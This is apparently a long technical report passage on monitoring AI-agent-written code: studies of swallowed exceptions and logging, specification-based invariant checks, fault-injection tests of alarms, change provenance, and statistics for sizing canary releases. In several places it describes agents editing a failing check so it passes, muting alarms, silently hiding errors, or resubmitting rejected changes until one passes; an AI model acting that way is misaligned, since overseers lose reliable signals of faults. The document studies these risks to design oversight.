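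The clearest difference was in exception handling, where agent-written files had 263 failed checks and human-written files had 185. Human-written files did worse on background tasks that run without supervision (96 against 80), and several other checks came out about even. These mixed results make it less likely that the scanner flags everything more often in agent-written code.

However, the findings are patterns in source code, not observed failures. Some handlers discard errors for good reason, such as letting a product page load when its recommendations fail. Parris acknowledges that the severity ratings are rules of thumb and that flagged code may be acceptable in context. The human-written files also came from other repositories, and Parris did not match them by type of software. A program that calls many outside services needs more exception handlers than a mathematics library, whoever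 writes it.

Parris worked alone and designed the checks around the hypothesis, so someone else needs to replicate the result. A few files can also dominate counts like these. In Parris's smaller pilot, one file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript.

Parris also had a language model apply the checks to three files. The model passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had reported as failed. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook quiet failures in review as well. But the study doesn't establish which verdicts were right, so some of the scanner's 22 failures could be false alarms.

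Parris hypothesises that training may teach models to avoid visible failure, because people who rate a model's code may penalise a crash more than a plausible wrong result. The study compared finished code and did not test this. To test it, Parris proposes comparing models with and without training on human feedback.

Missing context is another possible cause. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models often used generic exceptions instead of specific ones, and suggests that choosing a specific exception requires knowing how the whole application handles errors. Giving agents the project's error-handling rules should help if missing context is the main cause, but those rules alone may help less if the main cause is training.

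Independent work supports the narrower point that error handling is a weak spot. Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on code before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools. The most frequent issue was broad exception handling, in which one handler catches almost every kind of error. It accounted for 41,374 findings, or 14.9% of all issues in Python. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, Claude Code wrote a handler that ignored every error while loading a data file, though this was fixed within hours. The study didn't compare the AI tools' code with human-written code, and a broad handler may still report the errors it catches.

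*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. An agent made the same further change to the agent-written and human-written versions of each function, all of which had passed the existing tests. In 405 cases the change worked on only one version, and 64.7% of the time that was the human-written one. In these cases, the odds that the change worked on the human-written version were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had altered input checks or error handling (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

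Some of these changes were silent, such as returning an empty value where the human-written code raised an error. Others made the code stricter, so it rejected input with an error. A model acting as judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to the changed behaviour, so most had other or unknown causes.

Tests often don't run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent-written pull requests and found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested code, with miss rates as high as 81.0% in Python. A handler that the tests miss may run for the first time when a save fails in production.

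Broader comparisons don't show that agent-written code is worse overall. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted Claude Code commits 32% less often than human ones. This is encouraging, but revert rates only reflect faults that people notice.

Static analysis results can also favour AI-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found defects in 38.75% of Python samples by an OpenAI model and 55.47% of human-written ones. However, nearly half of the findings in the human-written code came from one rule against using parts of a program marked as internal. That rule has little to do with hidden failures, so the result doesn't contradict Parris's. Both results depend heavily on which rules the tool applies.

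Quiet failures can do further damage when agents build on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests from real projects' histories. Verified agent-written code was nearly as good a base for later work as human-written code, but when an agent didn't notice a mistake, everything after it was built on that mistake. A team can guard against this by comparing the reported successes of each important operation, such as saving an order or taking a payment, with a separate record of what happened. The team doesn't need to know why the code hides failures to do this.

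## Making agent-written code report its own failures

A monitor can check a price against the pricing policy only if the software records how it reached that price. If the shop's checkout stores only a total of $70, nobody can tell later whether the customer used one discount or two. Code usually keeps such records by logging, which means writing a short entry about an event as it happens, such as "member discount applied, 10%". The logging has to be in the code before release, because a team can't record events that have already happened.

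### What agents log

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects. In 45 (58.4%) of the 77 projects where either group changed logging, agents added, edited or removed it in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, and in 29 they did so in a larger share. The gap was modest, with agents in a typical project changing logging about 16% less often.

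Where both agents and people changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines of code, mainly because their pull requests were smaller. In pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two rates were almost identical. Agents logged errors much as people did, but were more likely to leave out routine entries, such as a note that an operation had finished. Those entries matter for silent failures, because a team that records only errors can't distinguish a job that ran correctly from one that never started.

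People seldom asked for logging. The researchers could see the task description or the project's standing instructions to agents for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, and only 61 (4.7%) came with an explicit instruction about logging. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed 67% of constructive requests, which matches 10 of the 15 instructions in task descriptions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%. Precise wording didn't obviously help, since agents followed three of the 11 detailed instructions and two of the four vague ones.

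Standing instructions did worse. Agents complied with three of 36 requests to add logging, although some tools may not have shown the agent the instruction file, and some changes may have contained nothing worth logging. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that the study's dataset ends on 1 August 2025, before recent improvements in AI code-writing. Current agents probably follow such instructions more often, but people still have to write the instructions.

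People made 72.5% of the later edits to agents' logging within the same pull request. They revised their own logging at least as often (in 81.6% of pull requests with logging changes, against 77.2% for agents), so these edits don't show that the agents' logging was worse. People usually fixed the agents' logging themselves without mentioning it in review. A team that stops reading agent-written changes therefore loses these fixes and can't detect the loss from its review comments.

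Ouatiti and colleagues conclude that teams should enforce logging with automatic rules that block a change, rather than rely on prompts. They didn't test this, but a team at OpenAI works that way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's product, about a million lines of code written entirely by Codex agents. The team tried putting its instructions in one large file, but this failed, partly because the file took up room the agent needed for the task and went out of date. The team turned its logging standard into an automatic check, with error messages that include instructions for fixing the code. OpenAI sells Codex, and the account gives no failure rates, so it shows that the method is practical but not how many faults it prevents.

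### Blocking swallowed errors

The same kind of rule can block exception handlers that swallow errors, a pattern that Parris's scanner found more often in agent-written files. A ban on empty handlers is easy to write, but it would still allow a handler that logs a warning and then returns "ok". A stricter rule would require every handler to pass the error on or return a failure status, even after a retry. The team could exempt a handler if it writes down the reason, but it should still count the errors that the handler discards, so that someone notices if product recommendations fail all day.

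The rule should also require code to preserve the original cause of an error. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, an evening summary failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a backup service's quota. The first error message included this cause, but three programs each dropped some of the detail as they relayed it, so the alert that reached a person was useless.

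Wu's records also suggest that automatic rules prevent repeated mistakes better than memory does. Someone fixed a missing import, a line that makes outside code available, in one script. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. The missing import crashed each script, but a handler caught the crash and skipped the new validation step, and every test still passed. Wu found that the only mistakes to recur were those that had been repaired without adding an automatic scan for them. The study covered one system for eight weeks, so some mistakes may not have recurred yet.

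### Declaring the expected effect

Each change should come with a prediction, made before release, of which runtime signals will move, by how much, and which will stay the same. Without one, a team that adds a discount and then sees a lower average payment can easily decide that the discount explains it. In advice on evaluating agents, Jarmak describes the general problem that people who choose a measure after seeing the results can keep adjusting it until everything looks stable.

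Someone who knows the pricing policy could write the first two columns of this table for the discount change. The third column shows what the faulty code would produce.

| Signal | Declared expectation | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that combine both discounts | Rise from none to about 10% | About 10% |
| Price paid on those orders | 72% of list price | 70% of list price |
| Average payment across all orders | Falls by about 80 cents | Falls by about $1 |
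| Price with one discount | Unchanged, at 90% or 80% of list price | Unchanged |
| Error rate and response time | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The fault is much easier to see in the second row than in the overall average. When an order combines the discounts, the correct price is always 72% of the list price, apart from rounding, so a single order at 70% reveals a fault. A good declaration therefore names the requests that the change affects and a measure that should barely vary among them.

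Declarations can be wrong too. If only 3% of orders combine the discounts, the first row will miss its target even though the code is correct. The team should investigate such a miss but needn't reverse the change automatically. A violation of the pricing policy is different, because the policy doesn't depend on a forecast of customer behavior.

### Writing the invariant from the specification

The shop can turn its policy into an invariant check on every order. Let *L* be the list price, *m* the member discount and *v* the voucher discount, with a discount of zero if the customer didn't use it. The price *P* must satisfy

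*P* = *L*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)

to within a cent. A $100 order with both discounts should cost $72, so the check rejects $70. It also rejects a price of $75, which a rule that set only a minimum would allow. With the 95% clearance voucher, the right price is $100 × 0.90 × 0.05 = $4.50, so the same check would catch the latent defect that produces minus $5.

The check has to calculate the price separately. If it calls the checkout's own pricing function, it will compare $70 with $70 and pass. It should take the discount rates from the pricing policy and the list price from the product catalogue, and use the order record only for the items bought, the discounts that applied and the amount paid.

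A person or a separately instructed model can write this check. The model should receive the policy and the format of the order records, but not the agent's code or tests. The person who gave the agent its task isn't the ideal author, because the one-line task may reflect that person's own misunderstanding. Similarly, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person directing an agent as the author of its code, so under the nuclear quality standard NQA-1, someone else must verify the work.

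*Closing the verification loop* (Keles, Menon and colleagues) describes using this approach for a whole system at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Engineers there used agents to build a service that stores messages and passes them between programs. Before the agents wrote the code, people stated the core invariants, including that every message the service acknowledged must remain available to read. The engineers checked the invariants in simulations with deliberate disk and network faults and against measurements from a staging environment, a realistic copy of production. One simulated disk fault exposed code that cleared data from memory before saving it to disk. The engineers say unit tests don't find such bugs, which appear only when a fault strikes at a particular moment.

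Keles and colleagues estimate that writing such specifications takes two to three times as much mental effort as writing the code. They also acknowledge that an incomplete set of invariants can create confidence in incorrect behaviour. For example, if the shop's policy excludes gift cards from vouchers but the formula omits this rule, every gift card sold at 20% off will pass the check.

### Keeping the alarm out of the agent's reach

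An independent check is little use if the agent can change it along with the code. An agent that sees an order fail the price check might conclude that the check is out of date and lower the expected price to $70. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since making a failing check pass is often part of the task.

Jarmak's own review system prevents this by reading its invariants from the base branch, the existing code that the change would merge into. A pull request can propose a different invariant, but it is still reviewed against the old one. If the invariants are missing, the review fails, because an empty set would approve everything. Faulty code could still get through if one pull request weakens an invariant and the next contains the code. To prevent that, a named person outside the task should have to approve any change to an alarm, its threshold or its list of recipients.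 The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to mute alarms in the monitoring service, where no pull request would record the change.

Some teams give agents much more control. In the OpenAI project that Lopopolo describes, agents write the tests, the release tools and the definitions of the production dashboards, and people may review pull requests but don't have to. This is fast, but if an agent misreads a requirement, the same mistake could end up in both a feature and the dashboard meant to reveal its faults.

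Agents can also disable a safeguard by accident. In Wu's system, an agent finished a task and saved a note saying so in a file with a harmless-looking name, HEARTBEAT.md. The system treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short acknowledgement. Another component removed these acknowledgements, so users received no replies for 13 hours. Wu then blocked agents' general file tools from writing to any file with a special meaning.

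The alarm should also keep working when the software it monitors stops. Wu describes a nine-hour outage of the program that carried the system's messages, during which three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter silenced both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another safeguard wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the program worked. For the shop, this means running the price check outside the checkout program and sending its alarms through a service that doesn't depend on the shop's servers.

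### Testing the alarm by injecting a fault

An alarm may never have sounded because nothing has gone wrong, or because it doesn't work. The most direct way to find out is to create the fault it should detect, check that it fires, and then remove the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation.

Wu's system shows why this is necessary. Each automatic check was an entry in a configuration file, with a field for the code to run. In 67 checks, that field had a different name from the one the program read. For each of these, the program ran empty code, which caused no error, and recorded a pass. Nobody noticed for months, until someone added a new rule, deliberately violated it, and saw the check still pass.

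The program that summarised the same system's results also counted checks that reported "fail" but ignored those that crashed and reported "error", so it could report that every invariant held when some checks hadn't finished. Wu also found checks that searched the code for a required phrase and matched the phrase in their own text. Reading the checks might have revealed any of these mistakes, but injecting a fault tests the whole path from the data to the alert, including parts that nobody thought to read.

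For the discount change, the shop could first test the check in a copy of production with an artificial $100 order that has both discounts and a price of $70. The on-call engineer should get a phone alert that identifies the order and the rule. A check that rejects every order would also pass this test, so the shop could next try an order priced at $72, which should produce no alert. An order priced at minus $5 should produce one, which would confirm that the check handles negative numbers.

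The shop should then break the monitor itself, for example by removing its access to the order database. This should trigger an alert that the check couldn't run. In the longest silent failure that Wu reports, which lasted 60 days, the operating system blocked access to a backup disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Jarmak recommends a separate "indeterminate" status for a check that can't be shown to have run. It also helps if each check reports how many records it examined. If 100 customers combined discounts in the past hour and the price check examined none of their orders, the count reveals the problem without anyone having to break the monitor on purpose.

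These tests need repeating, since a later change could rename a database field and leave the check with nothing to read. The shop could send one artificial faulty order through the production monitor each day, marked so that the accounts and warehouse systems ignore it. If the expected alert doesn't arrive within ten minutes, a second service should report that the monitor is broken. The price check must still process the marked order, or the daily test will always fail.

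Past incidents are a good source of faults to inject. Wu injected 16 faults into the live codebase, ten that repeated earlier incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The defences caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for the blind spots.

A working check that runs every five minutes would have caught the discount fault much sooner. The canary gets about five wrong orders an hour, so the first would arrive after about 12 minutes on average, and the alarm would follow within five minutes. By then the shop would probably have undercharged one or two customers by $2 each, compared with the 7,205 it undercharged when it had to wait for the finance team.

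### Recording who and what produced the change

When an alarm fires, someone has to find the change responsible and the instructions behind it. Mao and colleagues at WhatsApp recommend provenance tracking for this reason, and the later investigation also starts from the provenance record. The team has to create this record when the agent does the work, because a codebase's usual history doesn't reliably show which changes came from an agent.

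Language models generated all the code for the mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. The rest were listed under people's names, partly because agents had worked under human accounts early on.

Software can't reliably identify agent-written commits afterwards from their content. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested programs that try to do this. Of the 1% of commits that looked most like an agent's work, only 31.6% were agent-written, and these made up 5.3% of all agent-written commits. The study recommends that projects require agents to identify themselves and automatically check that they have done so.

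*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, is a useful starting point for what the record should contain. It has fields for the time, the version of the code, the tool and its version, the model, a link to the agent's conversation, and the lines that came from that conversation. It can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the text of those lines, which helps to identify them if someone moves them to another file. The draft has no dedicated field for a reviewer or an approval, so the shop would have to add one.

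The shop should also store the full instructions, the declared expectations and the result of each check. The instructions matter most here, because they would show that the agent never received the pricing policy. For each check, Jarmak recommends recording the exact version of the code tested, the version of the check itself and the environment it ran in. A pass applies only to that version of the code, so if the agent edits even one line after the price check passes, the check has to run again.

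An agent's summary of its session is no substitute for the original log. *Bridging the Gap* reports that AI-generated summaries of such logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. A summary of the discount task might read "implemented combined discounts as requested" and leave out the agent's choice to add the percentages.

The record must also survive the merge. Many teams use a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can discard notes attached to them. *Agent or Human?* suggests signed metadata that survives this step, whereas Cursor's draft leaves merge handling to each tool. The shop can test its process by squashing a trial change and checking whether someone can still trace a line of production code back to the agent's instructions.

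### The cost of more alarms and more data

Every alarm takes up someone's attention. Suppose a team releases 200 changes a week, eight of them faulty, and its monitors catch six of those. If the monitors also raise a false alarm for 5% of the 192 sound changes, the team gets about ten false alarms a week alongside the six real ones. People who usually find nothing wrong will start to ignore the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves about two false alarms a week, so three-quarters of the alarms are real.

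Exact rules help because a correct change shouldn't break them. The shop should also combine repeated violations into one alert, since a hundred orders at the wrong price need only one response. A missed forecast, such as fewer customers combining discounts than expected, can wait until working hours.

Storage costs depend mostly on what the code records. At 1,000 orders an hour, a one-kilobyte record of how the checkout calculated each price adds up to about 9 GB a year, which is cheap to keep. If the site instead writes 50 log entries of 200 bytes for each of its 100,000 requests an hour, it produces 1 GB an hour, or nearly 9 TB a year. The larger log is also harder to search. A rule that demands more logging everywhere could lead agents to write code that logs this much, so the rule should name the events to record, such as a completed payment. Logs can also create a privacy risk. The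 price check needs the discounts and amounts, but not the customer's name or address.

Monitors can also cause failures. Wu built a program to correct differences between the list of scheduled jobs and the jobs that actually ran. A bug in it created the same duplicate entry three times, because the program changed the schedule when it was only meant to inspect it. Wu no longer lets inspections change anything, and tries to retire an old safeguard before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks, though Wu cautions that other changes may explain the decline.

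## Releasing to a few users first: sizing and judging a canary

The shop's price check can raise a justified alarm after a single order, because a correct order never breaks the pricing rule. Most runtime signals are less clear. Some requests fail under any version of the software, so a team has to judge whether the canary has more errors than chance would produce. That takes traffic and time, which are both scarce when agents submit hundreds of changes a day.

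Dauginis and Chen argue in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that companies will need canaries as AI writes more code. They report that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. If that estimate is right, Waze needs other defences against the remaining three-quarters.

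### Setting up a fair comparison

A canary's share of traffic determines how much harm a bad release can do and how fast the team can gather evidence about it. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, a fault in the new version makes every request it handles fail, and the team needs two minutes to notice and reverse the release. A 1% canary would lead to 1,200 failed requests and a 10% canary to 12,000, but the larger one would provide evidence ten times as fast. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, starts each stage of a release on a single machine that typically handles at most 10% of the local requests. Google suggests starting with a small canary to check only for the clearest problems, such as crashes and failed requests, then moving to a larger one for subtler signals.

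The team also needs a control, a group of users who stay on the old version during the same period. Comparing the service before and after the release is risky because demand changes too. Google points out that a team that releases on a Monday may be comparing a business day with a weekend.

The fairest control is a freshly started copy of the old version with the same share of traffic as the canary. Both then start without frequently used data in memory and have to fetch it. Servers that have run for days already hold that data, so a canary compared with them may respond more slowly even if its code is sound.

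Software should assign each user at random to the canary or the control and keep them there. If it assigns each request separately, a response from the canary can change what a user's device sends next, and that request may go to the control. But when users stay in one group, a user who retries a failed payment ten times adds all ten errors to that group, so for some signals it is better to count affected users than failed requests.

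A canary can also harm its control group. If the new code overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well, such as a maximum response time that neither group may exceed.

Google advises choosing the signals that best indicate problems users would notice, and perhaps no more than a dozen of them. If twelve independent signals each have a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of good releases would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). Each signal's time window also matters. An "errors in the past hour" signal is useless for a 30-minute canary because half of the hour came before the release.

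A canary must also track signals that the likely fault would change. LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which an AI assistant put a token that prevents duplicate payments in the wrong part of a request, and the service dropped outgoing payments without raising visible errors. A canary would have needed to count completed payments to catch this, although the article includes a canary that monitors error rates in its list of controls that would have caught the fault within minutes.

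### Setting the pass rule

Suppose the canary and the control each get 1% of the service's traffic, or 10 requests a second. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, and a fault doubles that to 0.2%. The team has to choose a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound releases that its rule will reject. It also has to choose the rule's power, the share of faulty releases that it will catch. With *p*₀ as the normal failure rate and *p*₁ as the faulty one, each group needs about

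*n* = [*z*ₐ√(2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*ᵦ√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

requests. The value of *z*ₐ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 3.09 for 0.1%, while *z*ᵦ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first term in the brackets allows for chance differences between two sound versions, and the second for chance differences when the canary is faulty.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
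|---|---|---|
| Requests in each group | 14,300 | 34,000 |
| Time at 10 requests a second | 24 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reject if the canary has this many more errors than the control | 9 | 26 |
| False alarms in 200 sound releases | About 10 | 0.2 |

Counting errors confirms the second column of figures. After 34,000 requests each, two sound versions average 34 errors, and the gap between them typically varies by √(34 + 34), or about 8. Chance produces a gap of at least 26 about once in 1,000 releases. A faulty canary averages 68 errors, so the gap averages 34 and typically varies by about 10. The gap is then below 26 about one time in five, which matches the 80% power.

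These figures assume the team knows the normal failure rate from long experience. If it has to estimate the rate from the two groups, it needs about 18,500 requests in each group for the first rule (31 minutes) and 46,300 for the second (77 minutes). Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic would cut the original figures to about 8,000 and 18,300, because a very large control adds almost no chance variation. But the control would no longer be freshly started, so this comparison is safer for error rates than for response times.

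A pass means only that any fault is probably smaller than the size the team chose to look for. If a fault raised the failure rate to 0.15%, the stricter rule would catch it only about 18% of the time. After full release, the fault would cause an extra 43,200 failed requests a day. A team that can't accept that many has to plan a larger canary.

### Bake time and the authority to stop

Some faults take time to develop, no matter how many requests arrive. AWS waits at least one hour after each single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. A typical change reaches all regions in four or five business days. The longest wait comes early, when the team knows least about the change. AWS first published these times in 2020, and they suit a large cloud provider better than a small company, but the pattern is sensible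 to copy.

A canary should run through a busy period, because a slow database query may do no harm at night but cause a backlog at noon. For software that works on long jobs, such as encoding videos, Google recommends running the canary for at least as long as one job takes.

AWS normally starts releases only when engineers can respond quickly, which excludes nights, weekends and holidays. Many of its teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons. Agents can submit changes at any hour. If they submit 200 changes evenly over a day and the team releases for eight hours, about 133 arrive outside those hours. AWS warns that this kind of backlog makes the next release more likely to contain a fault. The team could limit how many changes an agent may submit overnight, or release the backlog in small groups the next morning.

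Software should be able to stop a canary without human approval. At AWS, the alarm that pages an engineer also starts the rollback, which is often under way before the engineer responds. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that Google's automated system may roll a change forward, roll it back or alert a person. A person should decide what to do if the canary received too little traffic, if data are missing, or if a signal misses its declared expectation without breaking a rule.

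Any engineer on duty should be able to stop a canary, and so should the agent that wrote the change. Restarting one should be more restricted, because if an agent can resubmit the same faulty change, the 20% chance of a miss applies to each attempt. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 49% after three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 67% after five. An agent may do this without trying to cheat, if it blames the first failure on chance, makes a cosmetic edit and tries again.

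*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that modify their own prompts, memory or tools. Lonkar divides one error allowance among all the proposed updates and tests each on fresh data. The method has been tested in simulation but not on a real agent, and dividing the allowance makes each test slower. A simpler rule for canaries is that nobody may resubmit a rejected change until someone has explained the failed requests and added them to the tests. If the explanation is "chance", a person outside the task should approve the second attempt, and the errors from both attempts should count towards the result.

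### Handling 200 releases a day

At 200 releases a day, the rule with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms daily. The stricter rule catches as many faults but produces one false alarm every five days.

False alarms take up people's attention and can also interrupt other releases. At AWS, a serious alarm on any of a team's services rolls back all the releases the team has under way in that region. This is a cautious way to handle faults that spread between services, but it means one false alarm can undo several releases at once.

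The stricter rule forces canaries to overlap. Two hundred 57-minute canaries a day add up to 11,400 minutes, and a day has 1,440, so about eight must run at once, or about 24 if the team releases only during an eight-hour working day. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because people find it hard to keep track of several and the changes can contaminate each other's signals.

Suppose two canaries each take a random 1% of users, and the second change breaks every request it handles. That breaks about 340 of the 34,000 requests in the first canary and about as many in its equally sized control. The increase is the same in both groups on average, but chance differences between them grow enough to raise the first change's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 18%. A team responding to such an alarm would investigate the first change, although the second caused the errors.

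Batching reduces the number of canaries. A team running one 57-minute canary at a time can run 25 a day, so each must contain eight changes. If 4% of changes are faulty and the faults are independent, 28% of batches contain at least one (1 − 0.96⁸). Rejecting a batch delays about seven sound changes along with the faulty one. Finding the faulty change by testing half of the remaining changes each time takes three more canaries, or nearly three hours. Batching therefore best suits low-risk changes, such as corrections to displayed text.

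Giving each change a separate user group keeps its effects out of the other changes' measurements without batching. Eight canaries with eight controls of the same size take up 16% of the traffic, and no user gets two new changes. But no canary tests the changes together. One change might rename a database field that another still reads under its old name, and both canaries would pass. With randomly overlapping groups, about 340 requests would involve both changes in 57 minutes. A team that separates its groups should then run a short canary of the combined version.

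A sequential test shortens the canary by letting the team check the results as often as it likes and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test allows only one check, at a time set in advance, but engineers rarely wait that long. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers repeatedly ran the ordinary tests in Kayenta, Netflix's automated canary system, to catch problems early.

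Repeated checks create false alarms because each one is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested each after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 measurements per version. Two ordinary tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the sequential test raised none.

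Their test compares the whole range of measurements, since an average can hide a few very long delays. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. Let *F*ₒ(*x*) be the share of plays that start within *x* milliseconds on the old version, and *F*ₙ(*x*) the share on the new one. The new version passes in principle if

*F*ₙ(*x*) ≥ *F*ₒ(*x*) for every *x*.

When this holds, the new version causes no more annoyance on average than the old one, under any measure of annoyance that never falls as the delay grows. So the team doesn't have to decide how much worse a ten-second delay is than a five-second one.

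The software draws each version's curve with a margin of error around it, and raises an alarm when the new curve is clearly below the old one at any delay. The margin for each curve after *n* measurements is

*ε* = 0.85 √[(ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*)) ÷ *n*]

where *e* is about 2.718 and *α* is the chance that the true curve ever strays outside its margin. At 10,000 measurements and *α* = 0.01, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the corresponding single-check test. Matching that precision takes about 3.3 times as much data, which is the price of checking at any time. Because the margin never shrinks to zero, the team also sets a tolerance, and the canary passes once the software can rule out any difference larger than that.

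In a real canary at Netflix, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. Both examples are successes from a service with a very large audience, so they don't establish how long a typical canary would take elsewhere. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that, on streaming data, statistical adjustment gave a further saving by removing some of the variation between devices that is unrelated to the release.

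The same test works poorly for rare errors. Netflix applies it to counts by comparing the times between events. In the worked example, the control has one error every 100 seconds, and the test would need roughly 400 control errors, or about 11 hours, to detect that the canary's error rate had doubled.

A simpler sequential test, based on Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, handles that case better. The score starts at zero, rises by 0.29 for each error in the canary and falls by 0.41 for each error in the control. The team rejects the release if the score reaches 6.7 and passes it if the score falls to −1.6. The amounts added and subtracted reflect the odds that an error is in the canary, which are even if the release is sound but two to one if it has doubled the error rate. The limits give about the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 80% power as the stricter fixed rule, and the team doesn't need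 to know the normal failure rate.

On average, this test passes a sound release after about 25 minutes and takes about 50 minutes to decide on one that doubles errors. If 5% of the canary's requests fail, the score reaches the limit in under a minute. At 200 releases a day, three to four canaries would run at once, down from eight. A team would do well to adopt sequential tests first, batch its low-risk changes, and use separate user groups for canaries that still overlap. It should also keep a minimum bake time, because an early pass on error counts doesn't show whether the release leaks memory.

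### What a clean canary rules out

Some failures should never happen, such as an order that breaks the pricing rule. Even if a canary handles *n* requests without one, the true failure rate could be above zero. The chance of *n* clean requests at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 18,000 clean requests, or 30 minutes of the 1% canary, that limit is 1 in 6,000. On the whole service, a rate just under that limit would mean about 14,400 failures a day.

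The same canary would miss a fault that affects one request in 100,000 about 84% of the time (0.99999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰). After full release, that fault would occur about once every 100 seconds. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the team needs about 300,000 requests, which takes more than eight hours with a 1% canary and 50 minutes with a 10% canary. Either way, the fault affects three requests on average during the canary. For rare faults, then, a team gains more from enlarging a canary that has already passed a small first stage than from running the small one for longer.

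The calculation works only for requests that run the changed code. If an agent changes how the shop refunds gift cards, a canary might handle 18,000 requests but only three such refunds. Three clean refunds are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. AWS addresses this by requiring a minimum number of requests to a particular function before the bake time can end, and gives 100 as an example. A hundred clean runs lower the limit to about 3%. This is still a weak guarantee for payments, but checking each result exactly makes every run more informative.

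When a change shouldn't alter behaviour, such as an agent's cleanup of old code, the team can copy live requests to the new version and discard its responses. Google notes that the team can also compare those responses with the real ones. Copied requests can cause trouble if they change stored data, so the shop could test its price calculation this way but shouldn't send copied orders to its card processor.

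### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Sometimes the changed code doesn't run during the canary. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within usage limits. Google released the code region by region without trouble. The new code ran only when someone added a certain kind of policy, and nobody did during the release.

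*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose checkout and payment processing suffered in the outage, reproduces Google's account of what followed. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code didn't handle blank fields properly, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting around the world.

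Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page had failed too. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

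A larger sample or longer bake time would not have revealed this fault, because the code could not fail until a policy triggered it. The code had already been live for two weeks. The policy was also a change to production, but it reached every region at once with no canary. Google has since promised to roll out such data gradually, put changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, and let requests through when a check of this kind fails.

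Google believes it would have caught the problem in staging if the feature had been behind a flag. That seems likely only if someone had also created a policy with blank fields in staging, because turning on the feature would not by itself have run the faulty line. A flag would still have let Google limit the damage by turning the feature on one region at a time.

Before ending a canary, a team can have the software count how often each new branch of the code has run and block the release if any count is zero. Someone then has to trigger the unused branch with an artificial request or record, such as one with missing fields. This check matters for agent-written code because agents often leave error handling untested, and ordinary traffic may not reach it. If nobody can trigger a branch safely, it should stay behind a flag, and its first real use should have its own canary.

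### Urgent security patches

Most users stay on the old version while a canary runs. That does little harm if the release is a new feature, but delaying a security patch gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. AI has made this delay more dangerous by helping people find flaws faster. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported in May that the eurozone's top bank supervisor was pressing banks to fix flaws faster.

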